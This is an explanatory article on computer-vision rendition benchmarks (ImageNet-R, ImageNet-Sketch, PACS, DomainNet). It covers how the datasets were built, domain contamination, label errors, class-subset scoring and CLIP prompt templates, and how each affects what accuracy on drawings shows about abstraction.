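# Sketches, Paintings and Cartoons as Tests of Abstract Object Recognition

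## What are rendition benchmarks, and what are they meant to test?

A rendition benchmark is a set of test images that show familiar objects in media other than ordinary photographs, such as paintings, cartoons, line drawings, tattoos, embroidery or toys. Computer vision researchers use these sets to test whether a program that learned to name objects mostly from photographs has learned, for example, what dogs look like or only what photographs of dogs look like. The four benchmarks that recur throughout the literature are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, PACS and DomainNet.

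A photograph of a lighthouse records the texture of the masonry, the gradual darkening from the lit side of the tower to the shaded side, the colors of stone and sky, and the true proportions. An oil painting keeps most of the colors and roughly the right proportions, but brushstrokes replace the texture of the stone. A cartoon drops almost all texture, fills the tower with flat red and white bands, reduces shading to one dark strip, and may show the lamp room far too large. A ten-second doodle has no color, no shading and hardly any detail. It is a leaning figure made of two converging lines, a box on top and a few rays. It keeps only the outline and the arrangement of parts, with a tall, tapering body and a small head that gives off light.

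Most people would recognize a quick doodle of a lighthouse, but some might call it a candle. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of ambiguity. It collected about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object from people who had 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw, then asked other people what a sample of the sketches showed. Both people and vision models gave a wider range of names to the 4-second sketches than to the 32-second ones. A very sparse drawing is sometimes a fair picture of several things, so a "wrong" answer does not necessarily show poor visual recognition.

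Some renditions are physical objects, which don't fit on a scale from photograph to doodle. A photograph of a plush lighthouse shows real shading and texture, but the lighthouse still counts as a rendition because it has the texture of fabric and the proportions of a toy.

### Classifiers, ImageNet and the score

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and picks one name from a fixed list. Developers give it a training set of many images, each with a label (the name of the object shown), and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its picks mostly agree with the labels. The developers then score it on a test set of images it did not train on. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the program's first choice is correct. Many papers report top-1 error instead, which is 100% minus top-1 accuracy.

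Most work on renditions uses models trained on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million images that people sorted into almost 22,000 classes. The standard version comes from a 2012 competition. It has 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). The organizers never published the test labels, so "ImageNet accuracy" in a paper nearly always means accuracy on the validation set.

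An ordinary test of this kind is relatively easy because the test images closely resemble the training images. A systematic difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and even a subtle one can lower accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as possible, again taking images from Flickr and giving nearly the same instructions to the workers who checked them. Classifiers still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on it, according to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020).

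Renditions are a much cruder shift. Researchers describe it in terms of domains, which are groups of images that share a style or medium. For instance, *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) lists four domains in PACS: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. A classifier trained on the photos and tested on the sketches has to cross from one domain to another.

### Why ImageNet lends itself to the test

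ImageNet's creators told annotators to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." (quoted by Hendrycks and colleagues). Although the rule had nothing to do with testing abstraction, it made ImageNet useful for that purpose, because the very large training set covers 1,000 kinds of object but has hardly any pictures of them in other media.

ImageNet-R collects the kinds of images that ImageNet told its annotators to exclude, such as paintings and drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", and paid annotators to pick out the images that were renditions of lighthouses. They did this for 200 of the ImageNet classes, so that classifiers trained on ImageNet could be tested without learning new labels. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, misclassified 7.9% of the ordinary images of those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

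The annotators did not follow the photo rule perfectly. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained a program to tell photographs from renditions and ran it over the ImageNet training images. They estimated that renditions make up 0.4% of the images under a strict threshold and about 1.2% under a looser one. That is roughly 5,000 to 15,000 images, or 5 to 15 per class if they were spread evenly. The estimate depends on how renditions are defined. The researchers counted images with fine-grained texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Still, "trained only on photographs" is slightly inaccurate for any ImageNet model.

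### CLIP and zero-shot classification

The idealization does not hold at all for a newer type of model. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. It was trained to match each image with its text. The model converts each image and each text into a list of numbers (an embedding). For a batch of N true pairs, training raises the similarity between the two embeddings in each true pair and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched pairings.

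This makes it possible to classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. Each class name is put into a short sentence, such as "A photo of a lighthouse". The model converts these sentences into embeddings and picks the one closest to the embedding of the image. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's labeled training images.

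"Zero-shot" means that the model did not train on labeled examples made for that particular test. It may still have seen similar pictures in training. CLIP, for example, trained on 400 million images from the web, which very likely included many cartoons.

### From accuracy to abstraction

Rendition benchmarks test whether a model that learned its classes from photographs can recognize them in drawings, which lack the photographs' surface texture and shading, and often their color. If the model still names the drawings correctly far more often than chance, the reasoning goes, it must rely on something the drawings and photographs have in common, and the obvious candidate is the structure of the object.

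High accuracy on renditions does not by itself show that a model recognizes objects by their structure. ResNet-50 has a 63.9% error rate on ImageNet-R, so it is right 36.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 classes. Clearly something carries over from photographs to renditions, but it could be a cue other than structure. A painted strawberry is still red, for example, so a model that relied on color would get some images right. High accuracy shows that a model recognizes structure only if the model has not trained on the medium, the test images are labeled correctly, and nothing except the object's structure gives the answer away.

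#### The model has not trained on the medium

A model trained on ten thousand cartoons of dogs can recognize another by its resemblance to them, without relating any of them to a real dog. Hendrycks and colleagues faced this problem when they compared training sets. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram images could help on ImageNet-R, but they declined to count it as evidence that more data of a comparable kind helps, because Instagram includes renditions, which ImageNet excludes.

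The problem is larger for models trained on web images in bulk. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that 7.9% to 13.9% of the images in LAION-200M, a collection of some 200 million captioned web images, are renditions, or at least 16 million pictures. They call this domain contamination, meaning that the training data contains images in the style the test was supposed to hold out, even if it contains none of the test images. This evidently raises accuracy on renditions. A CLIP model they trained on photographs alone was only about half as accurate on renditions as one trained on an equally large random sample of the collection.

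Test sets can also be contaminated. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 5% of the images in several well-known test sets, including ImageNet-R, belonged to the opposite domain. A model trained on photographs can easily recognize an ordinary photograph in a rendition test, but that success is not evidence that it can recognize drawings.

#### The labels are correct

If a share *e* of the labels in a test set is wrong, a model that recognized every object perfectly would score about 1 − *e*. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated *e* at no less than 6% for the ImageNet validation set. That is small next to an error rate of 63.9%, so label errors cannot explain why early classifiers failed on drawings. They matter more as models improve, because wrong labels account for a growing share of the remaining errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?*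 (2026) reports that on ImageNet-Hard, a test set of images selected because models get them wrong, between 42% and 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images with suspect labels. Selecting images this way concentrates bad labels, so the figure does not carry over to ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, but the last few points of a high score may still come from matching wrong labels rather than recognizing objects.

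With drawings, a label can correctly state what the artist intended even if viewers cannot tell from the picture. Norfolk terriers and Norwich terriers are separate ImageNet classes, for example, and Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 classes partly so that annotators would not have to distinguish renditions of the two breeds. Graduate students then reviewed the images again to check the labels.

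#### Nothing else gives the answer away

A cartoon lighthouse usually stands on rocks above a blue sea, and it may have the word "lighthouse" written under it. A model that had learned from photographs that towers beside the sea are lighthouses could classify the cartoon correctly with very little grasp of the tower's shape, and a model that can read could use the word alone. CLIP might do the latter, because it learned to recognize digitally rendered text from its web data. The filters that Hendrycks and colleagues describe for ImageNet-R deal with the label and the medium, and they do not mention scenery or lettering. Mukherjee and colleagues were stricter, telling the people who drew for them to leave out arrows, text and background, such as grass in a drawing of a horse.

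The medium itself can become a cue. If most of the origami in a test set depicted cranes, folded paper would predict "crane" quite well, whatever its shape. A model trained without origami could not exploit this correlation, but one trained on web data might, because the web may have the same imbalance. Radford and colleagues make the general point in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation if its training data and the test share it.

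### What "abstraction" means

As a working definition, abstraction is a model's ability to recognize an object in a medium it has not learned separately, using structure that stays the same across media. "Structure" here means the outline of the object and the arrangement of its parts. *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (2015), a paper on recognizing objects in both artwork and photographs, gives this definition some support. It names structure, spatial layout and shape as important characteristics for identifying objects. It also observes that the original interpretation of an image becomes harder to maintain as the image becomes more abstract. Abstraction in this sense is therefore a matter of degree. A model might recognize objects in oil paintings but not in doodles, or recognize giraffes across media but not potatoes.

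Related research also uses "abstraction" in other senses. Mukherjee and colleagues use "visual abstraction" to describe how people draw, keeping the features that matter for a purpose and leaving out the rest. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, uses the word for the ability to infer a rule from a series of visual patterns. A model could be good at such puzzles and poor at naming a sketched teapot, or the reverse.

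Accuracy on drawings does not establish abstraction, but for many purposes accuracy is all that matters. Someone sorting a clip art archive has no reason to care whether the software generalized from photographs or trained on a million pieces of clip art. The difference shows when a model is given images in a medium its training data did not cover. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a very simple statistical classifier working on the raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that resembled those digits. They interpreted this to mean that CLIP does little to solve the problem of brittle generalization, and that its approach is instead to train on such varied data in the hope that everything will be "effectively in-distribution".

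A careful experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues scored 17 vision models, most of them trained on ImageNet, by training a small additional classifier on labeled sketches to turn each model's internal responses into names. The resulting accuracy shows how well a model's responses separate a sketched lion from a sketched banjo once a classifier has been trained on them. This is a weaker kind of accuracy than a model's success at naming sketches after learning only from photographs, which has to be measured separately.

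## How were ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, PACS and DomainNet built?

All four benchmarks were built in much the same way. Researchers entered the name of an object and the name of a style into an image search, and people then removed the results that didn't fit. The sets still differ a good deal in which styles they include, how carefully the images were filtered and whether the styles are kept separate.

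### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues combined the class names with many styles and media, including paintings, cartoons, tattoos, graffiti, origami, embroidery, sculptures, plush objects and video games.

Paid annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, first filtered the results. Graduate students then checked the labels and removed images to which more than one label applied. For a cartoon of a dog chasing a cat, both "dog" and "cat" are reasonable answers, and a test that accepts only one would count some reasonable answers as errors.

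Some of the images in ImageNet-R are line drawings that Hendrycks and colleagues took from ImageNet-Sketch, which other researchers had published a year earlier. They left out mirrored duplicates, entirely black images and the "pirate ship" class, which they describe as incorrectly collected. They don't say how many drawings they took, but ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 images per class, so ImageNet-R's 200 classes would account for roughly 10,000 before the removals, or up to a third of ImageNet-R. Because the two benchmarks share these images, a gain on both is weaker evidence than a gain on two independent tests.

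The images in ImageNet-R have class labels but no separate style labels. In the catalog of ready-made datasets for the software library TensorFlow, each ImageNet-R record consists of an image, a class number and a file name. Researchers usually report one accuracy for the whole mixture, which can hide large differences between styles. Suppose that 40% of the images were photographs of toys and sculptures and 60% were drawings. A model that correctly named 60% of the toys and sculptures but only 20% of the drawings would score 36%, the same as a model that named 36% of each, even though the second model would be much better at drawings.

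Sculptures and drawings also test a model differently. A model has to cope with an unusual material to recognize a photographed bronze dog, but it has to do without surface texture and shading to recognize a dog drawn in a few pen strokes.

According to the TensorFlow catalog, the builders of ImageNet-R kept only images "that ResNet-50 models fail to correctly classify". If this is true, ResNet-50's accuracy on the dataset would be close to zero by design, and its failure would show nothing about renditions in general.

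The claim is almost certainly a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues mention no such filter in their account of the data collection, and ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of ImageNet-R correctly, or about 10,800 images. The description fits ImageNet-A, a separate test set of images chosen to be difficult for a ResNet-50. In the catalog, the claim also begins in lower case after a full stop, so it may have been left over from another entry.

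### ImageNet-Sketch

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test a new training method. No existing sketch collection matched ImageNet's classes and scale. The sketch part of PACS had seven classes, and a collection called Sketchy had 125.

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the name of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and restricting the results to black and white. They started with 100 images per class and deleted those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. They aimed for 50 images per class, the same number as in the ImageNet validation set. Because the sketches were collected independently rather than made by altering the validation photographs, the two sets differ in the individual objects, poses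 and viewpoints as well as in style.

Some classes had fewer than 50 usable sketches after cleaning, so Wang and colleagues filled the gaps with flipped and rotated copies. These copies add little information, because a model that recognizes a sketch of a teapot will usually recognize its mirror image too. A class with 25 sketches and 25 copies is therefore closer to a test of 25 images than of 50.

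Wang and colleagues say ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 images, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues count 50,889. The original results fit the larger number better. AlexNet, an early image classifier, classified 6,123 of the sketches correctly, and Wang and colleagues report its accuracy as 12.04%, which implies a total of about 50,900 images. Evidently the extra images were there from the start, and Wang and colleagues rounded the total.

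A search by class name can return the wrong images. ImageNet lists its "pirate ship" class as both "pirate" and "pirate ship". Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain what was wrong with the images for this class, but a search for "sketch of pirate" would mostly find drawings of people.

ImageNet-Sketch is a stricter test than ImageNet-R in one respect, because its images are restricted to black and white, so a model can't use color to identify the object. But this restriction does not exclude black-and-white photographs.

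### PACS

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS for a different kind of experiment, domain generalization, in which researchers train a model on several domains and test it on one it has never seen. PACS therefore supplies images for training as well as testing. Its name comes from the initials of its four domains. Researchers typically train on three of them and test on the fourth.

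PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Of these, 1,670 are photos, 2,048 are art paintings, 2,344 are cartoons and 3,929 are sketches.

Li and colleagues assembled the images from four sources and used classes that the sources had in common. The paintings and cartoons came from Google Images. The sketches came from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, two existing collections of drawings. The photos came from Google Images and Caltech256, a photo collection. Li and colleagues also list Sketchy, which contains photos as well as drawings, as a source of photos, but *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (Schmidt, 2021) lists it only as a source of sketches.

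Li and colleagues had two complaints about earlier benchmarks for domain generalization. First, the domains were all photographs that differed only in the type of camera or the habits of the people who collected them, and newer neural networks already handled much of that difference. Second, there was little practical reason to use these benchmarks, because anyone who needs more photographs can usually collect them. Paintings in a particular style, by contrast, may be too rare for anyone to collect enough to train a model.

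Li and colleagues checked whether the domains in PACS were further apart than those in VLCS, a benchmark made from four photo collections. They ran the images through an existing neural network, averaged its internal responses over each domain, and converted each average into a probability distribution. They then compared pairs of domains using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they diverge. The average divergence between training and test domains was clearly higher in PACS. This shows that the network responds differently to the styles, but not how much of the difference comes from texture, color or shape.

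### DomainNet

DomainNet applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected images of 345 classes in six domains:

- **Real:** photographs and other "real world" images.
- **Painting:** artistic depictions of objects in paint.
- **Clipart:** ready-made illustrations.
- **Infograph:** information graphics that contain the object.
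- **Sketch:** sketches found through image searches.
- **Quickdraw:** drawings by players of the online game *Quick, Draw!*

For every DomainNet domain except quickdraw, Peng and colleagues entered the class and the domain into several search engines, as in "aeroplane painting", and collected 1.2 million images. Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours filtering them. Two annotators looked at each image, and it stayed in the set only if both accepted it. About 423,500 images, or 35%, were left. If the annotators judged every image twice, they made 2.4 million decisions, or roughly one every four seconds. Requiring two votes helped to catch careless mistakes, but the annotators had little time to think about borderline cases.

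Peng and colleagues took the drawings in DomainNet's quickdraw domain from the game Quick, Draw! instead of searching for images. The game's data stores each drawing as a series of points in the order the player drew them. The researchers joined the points of each stroke with smooth curves and took 500 drawings per class, for a total of 172,500.

Publications give different sizes for DomainNet. The figures above add up to about 596,000, but a table in the same paper gives 569,010, probably because someone swapped two digits. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list counts for the six domains that add up to 596,006. A later "cleaned" version has 586,575 images, according to Schmidt, and the counts in the TensorFlow catalog add up to the same number. The cleaning removed 9,431 images, including 3,493 paintings but no quickdraw images.

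DomainNet's class list evidently comes from the game, which also has 345 classes. This explains some odd entries, such as "squiggle", "zigzag" and "animal migration". It also complicates comparisons between photographs and drawings. The "real" domain has 449 images of mermaids and 396 of flying saucers. Since mermaids don't exist, their images must show statues, costumes or other depictions, so a model trained on the "real" domain is partly trained on renditions.

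A class name can also mean different things in different domains. Peng and colleagues grouped "square" and "golf club" with buildings such as churches and castles. If the web images show town squares and clubhouses while the players drew four-sided shapes and the clubs used to hit golf balls, abstraction would not help a model connect them.

The search engines also supplied very uneven numbers of images. There are 445 paintings of apples but only 54 real images, and 504 paintings of angels but only 31 real images. The painting domain has only 10 floor lamps. A model trained on the other domains is therefore tested on very few painted floor lamps, and if it does badly on painted apples, the reason may be that it had too few photographs of apples to learn from.

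### The four sets compared

| | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 30,000 | 50,889 | 9,991 | 586,575 (cleaned version) |
| Classes | 200 | 1,000 | 7 | 345 |
| Average images per class | 150 | 51 | 1,427 | 1,700 |
| Styles | Many, mixed together | Black-and-white sketches | Photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | Real, painting, clipart, infograph, sketch, quickdraw |
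| Sources | Mainly Flickr; ImageNet-Sketch | Google Images | Google Images, Caltech256, Sketchy, TU-Berlin | Several search engines; *Quick, Draw!* |
| Selection | Crowd workers, then graduate students | Manual cleaning by the researchers | Classes shared by the sources | Agreement of two annotators, except for quickdraw |
| Includes photographs for training | No | No | Yes | Yes |

ImageNet-R covers the widest range of media, and ImageNet-Sketch covers the most classes. Only PACS and DomainNet let a researcher compare accuracy across styles without first sorting the images. However, "sketch" means different things in these two datasets, because PACS sketches come from collections of drawings, while DomainNet sketches are images that search engines returned and annotators accepted.

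### Photographs among the drawings, and drawings among the photographs

To check how well the filters had worked, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labeled 1,000 images from each of twelve test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The test sets included ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and the six domains of DomainNet, but not PACS.

ImageNet-R separates natural images from renditions by texture, which is fine-grained in natural images and flat or simplified in renditions. An image's appearance therefore matters more than its medium. A photograph with a watermark is natural, and so is a blurry or old-fashioned one if it keeps enough texture. A high-quality computer-generated image can also count as natural. A stylized object is still a rendition, even against an ordinary wall or bedsheet.

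The ambiguous group contains images with elements of both, such as tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back, sculptures surrounded by real objects, and images that consist mainly of text. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately collected tattoos and sculptures as renditions, so the two teams disagree about some images in ImageNet-R. An image that fails the texture rule was therefore not necessarily included by mistake.

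One annotator labeled the images, at 750 to 1,000 per hour. To speed up the work, a rough classifier suggested a label for each image, and the annotator corrected the suggestions in batches of 25. The researchers had trained this classifier to tell the natural test sets from the rendition test sets, so it had learned to treat everything in ImageNet-R as a rendition. An annotator in a hurry might have left some of these suggestions uncorrected, in which case the hand labels understate the number of stray images. To check the labeling in general, two more annotators labeled 3,000 images from the web collection LAION. The majority vote agreed with the original label on 93% of them.

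Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained more accurate classifiers on hand-labeled LAION images and ran them on the complete test sets. The table compares the two estimates. "Opposite domain" means renditions for DomainNet's real images and natural images in every other case.

| Test set | Opposite domain, hand labels | Ambiguous, hand labels | Opposite domain, classifiers | Images left after strict cleaning |
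|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 2.2% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 15,847 (53%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.7% | 34,564 (68%) |
| DomainNet real | 11.1% | 5.3% | 7.6% | 60,148 (34%) |
| DomainNet painting | 10.1% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 36,020 (48%) |
| DomainNet clipart | 4.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 30,536 (63%) |
| DomainNet infograph | 13.4% | 14.6% | 11.2% | 14,957 (28%) |
| DomainNet sketch | 2.4% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 48,974 (70%) |
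| DomainNet quickdraw | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 59,353 (34%) |

The classifiers put at least 5% of ImageNet-R in the opposite domain, but by the hand labels the share is well below 5%. By those labels, only three of these sets pass 5%: the real, painting and infograph domains of DomainNet. ImageNet-Sketch and DomainNet clipart fall just short, though with samples of 1,000 images the difference between 4.9% and 5% is within sampling error.

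The hand labels are probably the better guide for ImageNet-R, because a classifier that makes a few mistakes can greatly overestimate how common a rare type of image is. If 2% of a set were photographs and a classifier mistook 8% of the other images for photographs, it would put the share at about 10%. This problem was less severe in the validation sample from LAION, where a third of the images were natural.

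Stray photographs can't explain most of ResNet-50's 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet-R. Even if the model recognized every one of them, they would account for 2.2 percentage points by the hand labels, or 9.8 by the classifiers' estimate.

### The cleaned test sets

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then used their classifiers to make cleaned versions of the test sets. They raised the threshold until, in the LAION validation sample, 98% of the images that a classifier assigned to a domain belonged to it. This also removed many good images. The cleaning discarded about two thirds of the quickdraw domain, although the annotator had found no photographs among 1,000 quickdraw images, so the share of images removed doesn't measure how contaminated a set was.

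Cleaning can also remove whole classes from a test. ImageNet-R keeps all 200 of its classes, but ImageNet-Sketch loses nine of its 1,000 and DomainNet's real domain loses six of its 345.

Cleaning the test sets affects some models' scores more than others'. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one CLIP model on photographs alone and another on a random sample of web images. Across seven rendition test sets, the first model's average score fell from 22.0% on the original versions to 17.8% on the cleaned ones, while the second model's fell from 40.7% to 39.6%.

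Stray photographs in the original test sets would produce this pattern by inflating the photo-trained model's score. They may not be the whole explanation, because the cleaning also removed ambiguous images and many unusual renditions, some of which may have been easier for that model. Still, the photo-trained model looked better at recognizing renditions on the original test sets than on the cleaned ones, by about a fifth of its score.

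## How do class subsets, label mappings and scoring rules change the results?

To score a model on a set of renditions, researchers must decide which names it can choose from and which count as correct. These decisions can change the score by many percentage points, even with the same model and images.

### Why ImageNet-R has 200 classes

Hendrycks and colleagues used only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, partly to spare the annotators from telling apart pairs such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They also needed objects that people had depicted often enough, and renditions of strawberries, for instance, were easier to find than renditions of radiators. Finally, they wanted the models' errors to be egregious, such as mistaking a lighthouse for a strawberry. A model that mistakes a drawing of one terrier for the other has still recognized nearly everything about the dog.

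ImageNet-R's selection of classes favors things that people like to depict. These probably have more distinctive shapes than rarely depicted objects such as radiators, so accuracy on ImageNet-R may overstate how well a model would recognize drawings of ImageNet's classes in general.

The restriction also affects how a model's answer is read off. A classifier trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs, one per class, which it converts into probabilities. For ImageNet-R, researchers can ignore the 800 outputs for classes outside the test and take the most probable of the other 200. Suppose that a model produces these probabilities for a cartoon of a lighthouse (the numbers are invented):

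| Class | One of the 200? | Probability among 1,000 classes | Probability among 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic book | No | 40% | – |
| Lighthouse | Yes | 24% | 60% |
| Candle | Yes | 8% | 20% |
| All other permitted classes | Yes | 8% | 20% |
| All other excluded classes | No | 20% | – |

Restricting a model's answers to a subset of classes raises its accuracy or leaves it unchanged. A model that wrongly answers "comic book" when choosing among 1,000 classes can correctly answer "lighthouse" for the same image when limited to 200. The restriction can't make a correct answer wrong, because a correct class with the highest probability among all 1,000 also has the highest among the permitted 200.

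Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) found in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* that a ResNet-50's most frequent wrong answers were "comic book" for clip art and paintings, "website" for infographics and "envelope" for sketches. They write that the classifier "predicts the domain rather than the class". None of these three answers is among ImageNet-R's 200 classes, so restricting the model's answers to those classes hides a kind of error that is typical of renditions. But "comic book" isn't a bad description of a cartoon, and removing it forces the model to pick the object in the picture.

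Researchers can easily forget to restrict the permitted answers. In the TensorFlow catalog, ImageNet-R's labels are numbers from 0 to 999, as in ImageNet itself, so loading the images doesn't apply the restriction. *Hard or Mislabeled?* gives an idea of how much the restriction can matter, although it used photographs and the 200 classes of ImageNet-A. It counted the images for which a ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer and had little confidence in the correct label in each of ten different crops. The share of photographs that met this condition rose from 2.3% with 200 permitted answers to 6.9% with 1,000.

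### ImageNet-200, the matching set of photographs

Restricting the classes makes photographs easier to classify too. Rusak and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of the full ImageNet validation set but only 7.9% of ImageNet-200, which consists of ImageNet photographs from the 200 classes in ImageNet-R.

The fair comparison for ImageNet-R's 63.9% error rate is therefore 7.9%, a gap of 56.0 points. Using the better-known figure of 23.9% would reduce the gap to 40.0 points, because the model would have to tell apart many more similar classes in the photographs than in the renditions. This would hide part of the effect of the change in medium.

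Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) did the same when testing 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. When a shifted test set covered only some of the ImageNet classes, they compared results on it with results on photographs from those classes alone.

### ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 classes

The natural counterpart to ImageNet-Sketch is the full ImageNet validation set, because both require a model to choose among all 1,000 classes. These include Norwich terriers, which have upright ears, and Norfolk terriers, which have folded ones. A rough drawing may not show the difference.

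Some pairs of classes are impossible to separate even in photographs. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) notes that ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers and two classes for sunglasses. It also has a "tusker" class, although elephants with tusks already belong in the Indian or African elephant class. When the researchers ran OpenCLIP, an open-source CLIP model, on the training photographs labeled "laptop", it classified 36% as laptops and 45% as notebooks.

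A model could recognize every sketched laptop as a portable computer and still be marked wrong on about half of them. The same errors occur with photographs of laptops, so some of this penalty cancels out when sketches are compared with photographs. The penalty doesn't cancel out for classes that differ mainly in color or texture, such as some breeds and species, because a black-and-white sketch leaves out information that a photograph would provide.

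A model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet-R and 40% on ImageNet-Sketch isn't necessarily worse at sketches than at other renditions. The second score may be lower because ImageNet-Sketch has more classes to choose from.

### Mapping DomainNet onto ImageNet

DomainNet has its own list of 345 classes, so an ImageNet classifier can't be scored on it directly. The model can be retrained on DomainNet's labels, but then the result depends partly on the new training. Rusak and colleagues instead mapped the 164 DomainNet classes that overlap with ImageNet to 463 ImageNet classes, and called the resulting test set ImageNet-D.

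Most of the difference between 164 and 463 comes from ImageNet's finer categories. For an image in DomainNet's "bird" class, any of 39 ImageNet bird classes counts as correct. A model that mistakes a painted magpie for a goldfinch would get full credit, whereas on ImageNet-Sketch the same confusion would be an error. Rusak and colleagues handled ambiguous classes the same way, for example by accepting both "cellular telephone" and "dial phone".

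Although the mapping makes the test more lenient, the vanilla ResNet-50 misclassified 40.1% of the images in the "real" domain, compared with 23.9% on ImageNet, and both sets consist mostly of photographs. Stray renditions in the "real" domain and imperfect matches between class names may explain part of the difference. Comparing the domains of ImageNet-D with each other is therefore a fairer way to measure the effect of style. The error rate was 65.1% for paintings and 82.0% for sketches, which is 25 and 42 points higher than for real images. For quickdraw, it was 99.2%, close to random guessing.

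The choice of label mapping seems to affect models' absolute scores more than their ranking. Rusak and colleagues ranked several models on ImageNet-R and compared that ranking with the one on each domain of ImageNet-D. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, was above 0.8 for every domain except "real", where it was almost zero.

Two different datasets are called ImageNet-D. In 2024, other researchers gave the name to a set of computer-generated images that they had selected because four models misclassified them, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* describes. Scores on the two sets can't be compared.

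### Class names and prompts in zero-shot tests

In an ordinary classifier, each class is a numbered output, and its name doesn't affect the prediction. A zero-shot model such as CLIP compares the image with text containing the class name, so the researcher's wording is part of the scoring rule.

ImageNet took its class names from WordNet, a database of English words, and some of the names describe their classes poorly. Two classes are called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. If a researcher describes each class only as "a photo of a" followed by its name, both get the same text, and the model has no basis for choosing between them. Its answer can then be marked wrong even if it recognizes an origami crane as a bird.

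Less obvious problems with class names are also common. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) found that CLIP classified most images in the "balloon" class as airships, and that renaming the class "hot-air balloon" often fixed this. CLIP also scored "tusker" too low, a name that doesn't contain the word "elephant". The CLIP model in this experiment ranked the correct class first for 64.2% of ImageNet photographs and in the top five for 89.4%. Some of this 25-point gap reflects real difficulty in telling classes apart, but some evidently comes from the wording of the class names.

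Researchers can also change the prompt template, the sentence that surrounds the class name. Radford and colleagues reported that adding "a photo of a" before the name raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points compared with the name alone. They gained another 3.5 points by averaging each class's embeddings over 80 templates.

Newer models show similar effects. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2, a model of the same type, on the ImageNet validation photographs. They used both the WordNet names and a list of clearer names from OpenAI, which developed CLIP. The single templates in the table use a slightly revised version of OpenAI's list.

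| Text for each class | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| WordNet name alone | 81.1% |
| OpenAI name alone | 83.5% |
| "itap of a ..." (short for "I took a picture") | 84.5% |
| "art of the ..." | 81.4% |
| "a ... in a video game" | 80.0% |
| "a origami ..." | 79.9% |
| Average of seven templates, OpenAI names | 85.0% |

The art, video game and origami templates did worse than the name alone, as one would expect with photographs. They would presumably do better on matching renditions, but this experiment didn't test that.

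Researchers differ on whether to tell the model what medium an image is in. Two recent papers on protecting CLIP models against deliberately altered images include ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R and "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives "a photo of a" as its default template.

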